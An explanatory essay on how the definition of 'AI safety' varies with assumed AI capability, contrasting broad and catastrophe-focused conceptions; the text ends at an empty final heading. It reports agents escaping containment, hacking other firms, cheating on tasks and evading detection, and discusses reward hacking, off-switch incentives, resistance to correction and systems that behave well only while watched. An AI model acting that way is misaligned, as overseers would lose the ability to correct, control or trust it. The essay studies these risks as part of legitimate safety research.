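# What "AI safety" means, and how its scope depends on how capable AI is assumed to be

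## The term "AI safety" and the capability levels people have in mind

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing harm. Researchers, companies and governments all use the term, but they disagree about which harms it covers. Some use it to mean preventing any harm from AI, while others mean preventing catastrophe, and many engineers mean keeping the risk acceptable in one particular use. Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of AI each speaker has in mind, because what makes an AI safe depends on the system.

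A program that scores loan applications can only read a form and output a number. Someone who asks whether it is safe mostly wants to know whether it rejects people unfairly. That is hard to rule out. The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper *Frontier AI* points out that deleting race and gender from the training data generally fails as a remedy, because a model can infer both from names, locations and other details. Still, a bank that discovers the problem can switch the program off and reconsider the applications.

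AI agents in 2026 are language models that use tools such as web browsers to carry out long tasks with little supervision. *AISN #79*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped supposedly secure internal environments that summer and hacked into other companies (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that September that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks and had tried to evade detection. People ask whether such agents follow their instructions, whether their containment works, and what a criminal could do with them.

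Nobody has built a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) retells the story, in which the system works out that it could make more paperclips by turning the Earth into a paperclip factory. It also has a reason to stop its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. The worry is that people might be unable to correct such a system once it was running, and that there might be no second attempt.

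### A property, a field and a remit

People use the word "safety" for three things, one of which is a property of a system. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety of an AI system as its "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions".

"AI safety" is also the name of a research field, and researchers define its scope differently. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) covers the long-term risks of creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, cites a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues for a wider conception. The survey includes monitoring AI systems and making their surroundings safer, for instance against cyberattacks that AI makes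 worse.

Finally, "safety" can describe an institution's purpose, such as the remit of a government institute, the agenda of a summit or the contents of an official report. These remits are often narrower than safety as a property. A loan-scoring program that rejects good applicants because of where they live is unsafe by the glossary definition, yet it had little place at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, which concentrated on highly capable general-purpose models. A remit can also be broader than the definition. The *International AI Safety Report* has a chapter on "systemic" risks such as job losses, although its own glossary definition covers only misuse and malfunctions and has no obvious place for them.

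Where the boundary falls has practical consequences, most directly in law. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, explains that a definition in a statute determines what the law covers and what an agency may do under it. In many countries courts read such terms by their ordinary meaning, so a judge may not take "frontier AI" to mean what specialists mean by it. A poorly chosen term can also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade.

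Whether a harm counted as "frontier safety" also had some bearing on which governments discussed it. Before the 2023 summit, governments had discussed many other AI harms in bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Global Partnership on AI. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists nine countries that attended the summit but belonged to neither of those bodies nor to the G7, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

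How AI safety is described also affects its funding. Burden and colleagues think publicity for Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* may have contributed to later growth in research and funding. A donor who gives to "AI safety" could be paying for work on paperclip maximisers or on self-driving cars.

### Three levels and five concerns

A system's capability level is how much it can do compared with skilled people. A system below human level can do less than skilled people across most intellectual work, though it may beat them at one task. Examples are the loan scorer and AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any human and can do nothing else. A system at roughly human level is an AGI. Bengio and colleagues define AGI more strictly than many writers do, as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The level above AGI is superintelligence.

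These levels are coarse. The agents of 2026 are hard to place because one system can be far better than most people at one task and worse than them at another. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues called this unevenness "jagged", noting that leading systems answered expert-level questions in mathematics and science but had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Some researchers have stopped ranking intelligence and speak instead of "transformative AI", a term defined by a system's effects on the world. Burden and colleagues attribute the change partly to the vagueness of words like "superintelligence".

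Five concerns recur in arguments over what AI safety includes. Bias is systematic unfairness to some groups of people, which a model often picks up from its training data. Misinformation is false or misleading content that an AI system produces or helps to spread, including "hallucinations", which are errors that a language model presents as fact. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Extinction is the death of all human beings. Writers often include it under the broader term "existential risk", which also covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

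The five overlap. Misinformation can be an accident, as when a chatbot invents a medical fact, or a misuse of the technology, as when a government floods an election with AI-written lies. The UK government's discussion paper puts these two cases under separate headings. It also describes discrimination by a model as a kind of alignment problem, meaning a failure to get a system to act as people intend, because the developers never meant the model to discriminate. Burden and colleagues list routes to extinction other than loss of control that researchers have proposed, including catastrophic misuse and nuclear instability caused by new AI weapons and sensors.

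### How the scope has changed

The concern with superintelligence came first. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough for them to keep it under control. For decades this was speculation. The astronomer Martin Rees placed two of the best-known writers on the subject, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, at or beyond "the visionary fringe".

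Organised work on AI safety began in small groups. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It first aimed to build a safe superintelligence and only later turned to the dangers. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

Their work was largely theoretical. One example, described by Burden and colleagues, is a result about an AI system that always picks the action with the highest expected value. Its designers must decide how much value it should place on people pressing its off switch. If they set the value too low, the system resists being switched off. If they set it too high, the system tries to make people press the switch. If they make the system indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent. People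 cannot easily correct the system under any of these settings, and the argument does not depend on any particular system existing.

By the time *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, neural networks had become good at recognising images and playing video games, so safety researchers had real systems to experiment on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out a research agenda for such systems. It equated "AI safety", as the public used the phrase, with reducing the risk of accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system produces harmful, unexpected results. It used an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example and sorted the robot's possible accidents by where the design goes wrong.

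If the designer gives the robot the wrong objective, it may knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean (a negative side effect), or disable its own vision so that it sees no mess and earns its reward for a tidy room (reward hacking). The designer may instead have the right objective but be unable to check it often enough (the problem of scalable oversight). For example, the robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and it cannot ask the owner every time. In the remaining cases, the objective is right but the learning goes wrong. The robot may put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out mopping strategies (unsafe exploration), or take habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

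Even a cleaning robot of very modest ability is hard to keep from doing unintended damage. A designer can penalise it for breaking the vase, but not for every other thing it might break. The designer could instead penalise all change, in proportion to the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the room's present state and its starting state, but the robot would then have a reason to stop anyone else from changing the room. A better penalty would compare the present state with the state the room would have reached if the robot had done nothing. But suddenly doing nothing may itself be harmful if the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.

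Amodei and colleagues worked at this level because, they argued, discussion of superintelligent agents could become "unnecessarily speculative" and imprecise, while practical problems with current methods were ready for experiments. They expected those problems to matter more as systems grew stronger. They also said they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and security, but they did not cover it. Their paper extended "safety" to weak systems but dealt only with accidents.

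David Krueger, who has long researched existential risk from AI, gives a more political account in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*. Krueger recalls that people in the field adopted "AI safety" around 2015, in what Krueger sees as an effort to make concern about existential risk respectable by widening the label to cover problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. Some people in the field then found the label too broad and popularised "AI existential safety" instead. Others spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety, a distinction Krueger disliked because it implied that the existential danger was far away.

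This is one participant's interpretation of other people's motives, and nothing in *Concrete Problems* confirms it. The two accounts could both be true, since a research agenda can be both more tractable and more respectable. Krueger's claim that the widening only partly succeeded has better support. Five years after *Concrete Problems*, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* still defined the field by the long-term risks of AGI, and its next sentence cited *Concrete Problems* as a landmark.

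The accident categories have been useful for discussing AI at both low and high levels of capability. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of them to real cases and finds that existing frameworks do not adequately address some aspects of those cases. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on the same 2016 categories to explain how systems built with good intentions might lead to catastrophe.

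Governments adopted the term in 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's discussion paper for the event divided the risks into three groups. Societal harms covered the degradation of public information, disruption to jobs, and bias. Misuse covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and disinformation. Loss of control could happen in two ways. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI until they could not easily take them back, or AI systems might seek influence for themselves. The paper called the second possibility controversial and noted that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely.

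All of this applied only to "frontier AI", which the paper defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. It explicitly excluded powerful narrow systems such as AlphaGo. The paper named lending as a field where biased decisions can do serious damage, yet it oddly covered unfair loan decisions made by a general-purpose model but not the same decisions made by a small scoring program.

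The summit's agenda was narrower than the discussion paper, which had separate sections on bias and jobs. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* said the meeting would focus on misuse and loss of control because other bodies were already working on other harms, and that this was "not to minimise the wider societal risks". Gizmodo's *This AI Safety Summit Is a Doomers Paradise* (2023) predicted that anyone hoping for a practical discussion of near-term harms would be disappointed. That was a fairer criticism of the agenda than of the discussion paper. CSIS identified four risk categories in the summit's discussions, one of which was safety and "societal diffusion".

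The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence chaired by Bengio. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as the more dramatic risks. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped those four subjects and limited the report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It groups these risks into malicious use, malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of control), and systemic risks to jobs and human autonomy, with no separate heading for extinction. It covers misinformation mainly as deliberate manipulation and as a result of unreliable models.

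The narrowing was a division of labour. Bengio and colleagues say they want to complement assessments of the broader concerns, such as the one by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio also co-chairs. That panel's preliminary report, released in July 2026, covers seven domains, including human rights, democracy and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report with "safety" in its title thus stopped covering bias within a year, although no one involved had argued that biased systems were safe.

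## The broad definition: safety as preventing any harm from AI

On the broad definition, AI safety includes all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend this view, which they call the Safety Conception, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They propose that a research project belongs to the field if and only if its aim is "preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias as a topic in 2026 because other bodies were covering it, but on this definition research on bias is AI safety whoever does it.

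The broad definition classifies research projects by their aim, so a project can count as AI safety even if it fails to reduce any harm. It does not determine whether a particular chatbot is safe. It also covers harm done before anyone uses a system, such as environmental damage from training or poor treatment of the workers who process the data.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude from the broad definition that researchers on bias and researchers on bioterrorism should publish at the same conferences and have a voice in the same political discussions. They also want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to be open to projects that aren't about catastrophe.

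### The concept people profess and the one they apply

Many AI safety researchers would probably agree with the broad definition if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that these researchers often work with a narrower one. Their argument uses the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which actually determines how they apply a word. For example, if an admissions officer claims to choose on merit but always favours the children of former students, the officer's operative concept of merit differs from the manifest one.

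Their evidence is mostly quotations. Wikipedia's article on AI safety defined the field as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" and added that the field was particularly concerned with existential risks. A 2022 guide to the field by the researcher Sam Bowman used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. Krueger also observes that people now use "AI Safety" as shorthand for existential safety, although the term covers more.

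These quotations show how people describe the field. If researchers also use the concept in their work, it should be visible in what they publish and whom they work with. Two later studies examined both.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept the 6,442 that dealt with AI safety or ethics. They labelled each paper by its share of safety and ethics keywords, then mapped which authors had written together. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. Only 16.9% of safety-ethics author pairs were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The separation is incomplete, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both lists. Co-authorship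 data also cannot show whether people read each other's work.

The other study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers by title and abstract. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and only eight safety papers mentioned race. Some of this gap comes from the sorting rules, which allowed each paper only one main class and assigned discrimination to ethics. Counting all 254 papers focused on race, whatever their class, avoids most of this problem, and three of those described racial harm in terms of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini seem to be right that researchers apply a narrower concept of safety than they profess, at least at the large AI conferences.

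### Two purposes and three imagined communities

Even if researchers are correctly applying a narrow concept of AI safety, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they should change it. Their method is "conceptual engineering", which means asking what a concept is for and then choosing the version that best serves that purpose. In their view, the concept of AI safety should explain what makes typical AI safety projects part of one field, and it should help reduce the harm that AI does. A definition affects harm only indirectly, because it can influence which projects get priority and which experts governments consult.

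The broad definition of AI safety includes any work that aims to prevent harm from AI. It therefore groups together researchers who share no methods, such as one who asks whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power and another who builds a filter to detect inputs unlike those a model was trained on.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the rival definitions explain this less well. The catastrophe definition limits AI safety to very large or irreversible harm, mainly from advanced systems. But most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and techniques for interpreting a model or making it robust apply to small harms as well as large ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they were trained on. However, it is disputed how far weak and strong systems fail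 for the same reasons.

They also criticize the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems and estimates and manages the risks. This view would exclude research on power-seeking and proposals to license developers according to the computing power they use. The criticism works against a rule that AI safety work must use the methods of safety engineering. But an engineer can hold that a system is safe when its risk is acceptable in its setting without accepting this rule.

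A defender of the catastrophe definition could answer that experiments on current models count because they will help with future ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this assumes the lessons will carry over. Two teams could also run much the same experiment, and only the team that tied its work to future systems would be doing AI safety, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call gatekeeping. Their own definition has a milder version of the same problem because it classifies work by its aims. If one team makes an image classifier more robust to protect pedestrians and another does it to win customers, only the first is doing AI safety.

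For the second job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imagined research communities. The first ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and governments consult its experts on the same basis. The second does this only for catastrophic harms from future systems. The third considers any harm, but only projects that use engineering methods. They conclude that the first would reduce harm most, because the others give useful projects lower priority before anyone has assessed them.

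They also give reasons that do not depend on the ranking. Work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. Researchers with broader social expertise might have insights that help with catastrophic risks too. And if safety meant only preventing future catastrophe, companies could talk about it while resisting effective regulation, a practice critics call "safety-washing".

The central comparison is partly true by construction. If two communities have the same budget and rank projects perfectly, the one choosing from all harm-reducing projects can never do worse than the one choosing from only some of them, because it could always pick the same projects. This holds for any budget and any list of projects, but not necessarily for communities that rank projects badly.

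It also compares what single communities achieve, rather than the total harm prevented, which is what matters. In the second scenario, researchers on bias could carry on in a separate field with its own conferences and funding, much as many do now, and the total might be the same. To show that separation does damage, Harding and Kirk-Giannini need evidence that it reduces insight, funding or political influence, which they make plausible but don't measure.

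### What still falls outside, and the argument in *Science*

The broad definition does not cover every moral question about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much work on power and legitimacy, that is, on who may rightfully make decisions about other people. For example, even if a bank's loan scorer treated everyone equally well, someone could still question whether a private company should have that much say over who can buy a house.

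The broad definition also mostly excludes work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, since compensating a rejected loan applicant does not prevent the next rejection. It excludes some work on explanation too. Telling applicants what they would have had to change to get the loan helps them understand and challenge the decision, even if it does not improve the program. Research on AI's benefits, such as new forms of political representation, is also outside the definition. But a project can belong to more than one field. An audit, for example, might both help compensate past victims and prevent future harm.

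The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a more political case for breadth in "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science* in July 2023. They opposed a narrow technical approach. In his summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar calls for "sociotechnical" safety, which treats an AI system as one part of a larger arrangement of people and institutions. A program that scores loan applicants accurately can still do damage if the bank's staff never question it and rejected applicants have nobody to appeal to, and testing the program alone would not reveal this problem.

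Lazar and Nelson wrote that, without checks, people use digital technologies to gain wealth and power at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. They concluded that making advanced AI safe "means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too", a passage quoted in Fearnley and Habli's *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The broad definition covers these risks when they are harms, such as a distorted election. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include such harms but leave to other fields the question of who should hold power, which Lazar and Nelson raise in their title.

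The argument is still in use. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) quotes their statement that "only" a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. That claim is stronger than the argument requires. A purely technical filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent limits one danger, even if many others remain.

Nelson also disputes that the broad definition is new. In a reply reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Nelson said that academic researchers and companies' trust-and-safety teams had always worked with a broad idea of safety, and that the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried to narrow it. Albergotti, a technology journalist, writes that for most of the previous decade only a small group of people who worried about catastrophe used the phrase "AI safety". Both may be right, because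 researchers and companies could have worked with a broad idea of safety without using that phrase.

### A count of what safety researchers study

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a systematic review to test whether AI safety research already covers many kinds of harm. If it does, the broad definition describes the field as well as proposing what it should be. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic papers. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, from design to removal.

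The search finished on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, and produced 2,666 papers after duplicates were removed. To find influential work missing from the indexes, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh traced other papers from 11 well-known ones, which added 117. They screened all 2,783 by title and abstract, then read the remaining ones in full. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or applied only to one narrow domain. That left 383, about one in seven.

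They sorted these papers into eight types of risk, building on an earlier scheme from DeepMind:

| Type of risk | Example of the problem | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier fails when its inputs or training labels contain errors | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring | People cannot see how a system reaches its decisions | 72 |
| System misspecification | Developers get the system's requirements wrong | 66 |
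| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals differ from what people want | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration | A system breaks safety limits while learning by trial and error | 54 |
| Adversarial attack | Someone alters an input or the training data to cause a failure | 49 |
| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions change after training | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system tampers with its own reward or resists correction | 20 |

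The numbers add up to 475 because some papers address several types. The few papers directly about existential risk fall under undesirable behaviour, the smallest group. Much of the work was practical. Researchers developed and tested algorithms in 115 papers and trained agents in simulation in another 86. Only seven papers involved real-world testing. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), one of the two reviewers concludes that AI safety belongs with the older safety disciplines in aviation, nuclear power and medicine.

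Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge several limits to their review. They left out forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of catastrophic risk takes place. They included few preprints, although AI researchers often publish there first. They assigned many of the keywords themselves, which involves judgement. The review also covers the field only at one point in time, and the field is changing quickly.

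The review shows that plenty of peer-reviewed research with a safety motive does not explicitly concern extinction. It cannot show how many researchers worry about extinction, because someone who studies interpretability for fear of a future superintelligence may write a paper that mentions only present-day classifiers. It also cannot settle which definition is right, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had to decide what to treat as safety research before they could count it. For example, including "robust" as a search word helped to bring in work on noisy data, which became the largest group.

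The range of work they found also differs from the range that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want. None of the eight types is bias or misinformation, and the search had no term for fairness. Most of the papers are about making systems reliable. An engineer could accept all of them as safety research and still think that research on discrimination belongs to another field.

The field has grown a great deal since the cut-off. Silva found that safety made up 0.5% of conference papers in 2020 and 6.4%, or roughly 1,300 papers, in 2025. These figures do not extend the earlier count, because Silva defined safety as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe in highly capable systems, and put the robustness of narrow models in a separate class. That class would probably have included most of the 110 papers on noise and outliers. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched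 several of the same conferences by keyword, counted fairness and toxicity as safety topics, and found that about 12% of papers in 2025 were on safety. Differences in conferences and methods explain part of the gap, but the definitions alone would make the totals hard to compare.

### Would a broad field neglect catastrophe?

Some people worry that if AI safety included every harm, work on preventing catastrophe would lose out to problems that are easier to see. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would lose only its automatic priority. A field that ranks projects on merit would still put it first if it proved to be the best way to reduce harm, and otherwise it shouldn't come first. They suspect it won't prove to be the best way. They wrote this before the agent escapes of summer 2026, which could reasonably change the ranking.

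The reply is logically sound, but someone has to do the ranking. Suppose one project would almost certainly prevent a thousand unfair loan refusals a year. Another would lower the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by somewhere between one in a billion and one in a hundred thousand. The second project saves one life on average on the low estimate and 10,000 on the high one. The ranking of the two projects depends on which estimate is closer to the truth, and nobody can measure that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not say how to make such comparisons.

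There is also reason to doubt that researchers now choose their topics on merit. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers from leading 2025 conferences for work on how generative AI affects people's minds. They found ten papers on harms to thinking or mental health. Two papers were on addiction, and none were on deskilling (losing abilities through reliance on AI). A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but the shortage is striking for a problem that gets so much public attention.

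Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why attention goes elsewhere. Companies work on harms that the law already covers and on those that put customers off. Some harms are easier to recognise than others, and some are easier to make progress on, which matters to academics who need to publish. Universities also tend to follow the industry's agenda. Chalkidis and Søgaard say the list rests heavily on their own perception and needs testing. If they are right, a broad field would face the same pressures, and harm from systems that do not yet exist would be at a disadvantage because it is hard to recognise and study.

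So far, research on catastrophic risks has not been neglected. The work Silva counted as safety overtook ethics work between 2020 and 2025. But it grew while it had a largely separate identity, so its growth is poor evidence of how it would fare in a merged field. Whether concern about extinction takes attention from present harms is a separate empirical question.

Bad ranking would hurt a narrow field too, since its members could choose the wrong catastrophes to work on. But a separate budget ensures that some money goes to preventing catastrophes even when reviewers undervalue that work. Someone who trusts reviewers to compare very different harms therefore has good reason to merge the fields, while someone who expects them to favour familiar, measurable harms has reason to keep a separate budget.

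Kasirzadeh offers a different reassurance, that work on present harms can build towards protection against larger ones. Early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict airworthiness rules as people learned from decades of failures. This was possible because even the worst crash left people to investigate it and other aircraft to improve. People who fear an uncorrectable superintelligence doubt that there would be a second attempt, so the analogy assumes what they dispute. It is more convincing for today's agents, whose failures people have so far been able to study and repair.

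### Does "any harm" tell researchers what to do?

A definition this broad may give little direction. Fearnley and Habli, who study safety engineering, warn that if everything is a safety issue, the concept could become "operationally meaningless". They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the Bletchley summit declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti compares the broad definition to making a workplace safety agency also responsible for discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

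Part of this criticism is misplaced, because a definition doesn't have to set research priorities. Medicine covers all disease, and doctors decide whether to study malaria or migraine using standards that aren't part of its definition, such as how many people a disease affects and whether a treatment works. AI safety researchers could do the same, though they would need to agree on the standards.

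A more serious problem with the boundary is that a company could describe almost any improvement to its product as safety research, since even making a chatbot more accurate reduces misinformation. Fearnley and Habli warn that conflating safety with other good properties makes this easier. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's complaint about safety-washing therefore also applies to the broad definition, unless someone checks a project's actual purpose.

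People also disagree about what harm is. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025), in *Risk of What?*, note that system safety engineers have for decades concentrated on physical harm to people, property and the environment, and now face growing pressure to include harms that AI causes through social systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that AI safety work generally assumes that a given outcome is harmful and that people can measure it. Nearly everyone would agree that instructions for making a bioweapon are harmful. But when Google's Gemini model produced images of America's founding fathers as Black in 2024, people who wanted to reduce harm from image generators disagreed about whether the fault was too much correction for bias or too little care in applying it. The broad definition counts research on either fault as AI safety, but it doesn't settle which one to fix.

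## The catastrophe definition: safety as preventing disaster from advanced AI

On the catastrophe definition, AI safety is work to prevent very large or irreversible harm, mainly from advanced systems. This definition avoids many disputes about what counts as harm, since people who disagree about how AI should depict the founding fathers can agree that human extinction would be terrible. But it relies heavily on claims about systems that nobody has built.

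### How its holders word it

Few researchers exclude smaller harms outright. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines machine learning (ML) safety research as work to make the adoption of ML more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail ...". Long-tail risks come from rare events with extreme effects. One of the paper's examples is the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and erased a trillion dollars in minutes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini read "long-tail" as roughly a synonym for "catastrophic", which is a little too strong, because the paper also applies the term to self-driving cars confused by unusual stop signs, such as one printed on a shirt.

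Harding and Kirk-Giannini also quote a warning from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. In that paper, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues are reporting what a number of experts have argued. Their own definition, given later, is broader. They want AI systems, "including (but not limited to)" those more intelligent than humans, to act reliably in ways that are not harmful or dangerous.

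In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak mentions the broad sense of "AI safety" but explicitly limits the essay to technical ways of preventing large-scale harm. Barak adds that technical means alone cannot deal with some other harms, such as mass surveillance.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, states this view most starkly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), written mainly by Rob Bensinger, argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue long-term goals, that developers don't know how to give it the right ones, and that with the wrong ones it would take control of resources people need to live. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon.

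### No second attempt

Engineers can usually learn from failure. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, who credit better theory with cutting the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Aviation has also improved partly by learning from disasters. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how Boeing took shortcuts on its 737 MAX to keep up with competitors, and 346 people died in two crashes within five months. Regulators grounded the aircraft after those crashes, but rules made in response to a disaster cannot prevent the first one.

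In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that humanity would not survive its first disaster with superintelligence. He calls the first time people run a system able to kill everyone the "first critical try". People can experiment on weaker systems beforehand, but some problems may not appear until a system is dangerous. For instance, a system might behave well only because it has no real chance of taking over. MIRI compares testing such a system to watching how someone uses power in a board game to find out whether they would abuse real power.

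Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries. In his view, the problem is so dangerous because they have to succeed the first time.

This argument depends on the first serious failure being final, and not everyone who works on catastrophic harm believes it would be. One of Barak's six theses is that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. If so, researchers could learn from at least some failures of very powerful systems, as investigators do from plane crashes.

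### Resistance to correction

A loan scorer that unfairly rejects people from one district does nothing to stop the bank from retraining it, but a more capable system might resist retraining. MIRI's explanation starts from the premise that a system is useful for long tasks in a changing world only if it keeps finding ways around obstacles.

Suppose a system's goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle, as a wall would be. A person who tries to switch the system off or change its goal is also an obstacle, because the ball is then less likely to reach the top. The system can treat people as obstacles without fearing death or disliking them. MIRI compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because that helps it win.

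In a weak system this tendency is a nuisance. But if a system can plan much better than its overseers, they may be unable to correct it, which would make a mistake in its goal permanent.

The argument depends on a system being persistent as well as capable, because a very capable system that only answered questions might have no reason to resist anyone. MIRI replies that persistence and skill at long tasks go together, and that companies are deliberately building systems with both. The agents that escaped their containment in summer 2026 to cheat on their tasks are some evidence for this, but they don't show that a system would defeat a determined attempt to shut it down.

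### The size of the stakes

People who use the catastrophe definition argue that even a small chance of human extinction can outweigh a smaller harm that is certain, such as someone losing a house because of an unfair loan decision. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent any future generations.

A simple calculation shows how this works. All the numbers in it are invented, apart from a rounded world population. A donor can fund one of two projects. One fixes a hospital's faulty triage program and is certain to save 10,000 lives. The other is research on controlling superintelligence, which would remove one-thousandth of whatever risk of extinction exists. If the probability of extinction is *p*, the research saves on average

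*p* × 1/1,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 × *p* lives.

| Assumed probability of extinction | Average lives saved by the research | Better project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800,000 | Research |
| 1% | 80,000 | Research |
| 0.125% (1 in 800) | 10,000 | Equal |
| 0.01% | 800 | Triage program |
| 0.0001% (1 in a million) | 8 | Triage program |

Most of the well-known estimates are far above 1 in 800. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures ranging from 10–20% (the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.99% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy). Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, gives no number but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". These people aren't all estimating the same thing, since "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

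The result is just as sensitive to how well the research works. If the research removed only one part in 100,000 of the risk, it would save 8,000 lives on average even at a 10% probability of extinction, and the donor should fix the triage program. Counting future people favors the research. If 800 billion lives were at stake instead of eight billion, the original research project would break even at a 1 in 80,000 probability of extinction.

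High stakes are a reason to fund work on preventing catastrophe, but a weak reason to define AI safety as that work alone, since a broader field that ranked projects on merit could fund the same research. The arguments about second attempts and resistance better support a separate field, because they imply that researchers need unusual methods to find a system's faults before it fails, even if the system is hiding them.

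### Safe at a 50% chance of killing a billion people

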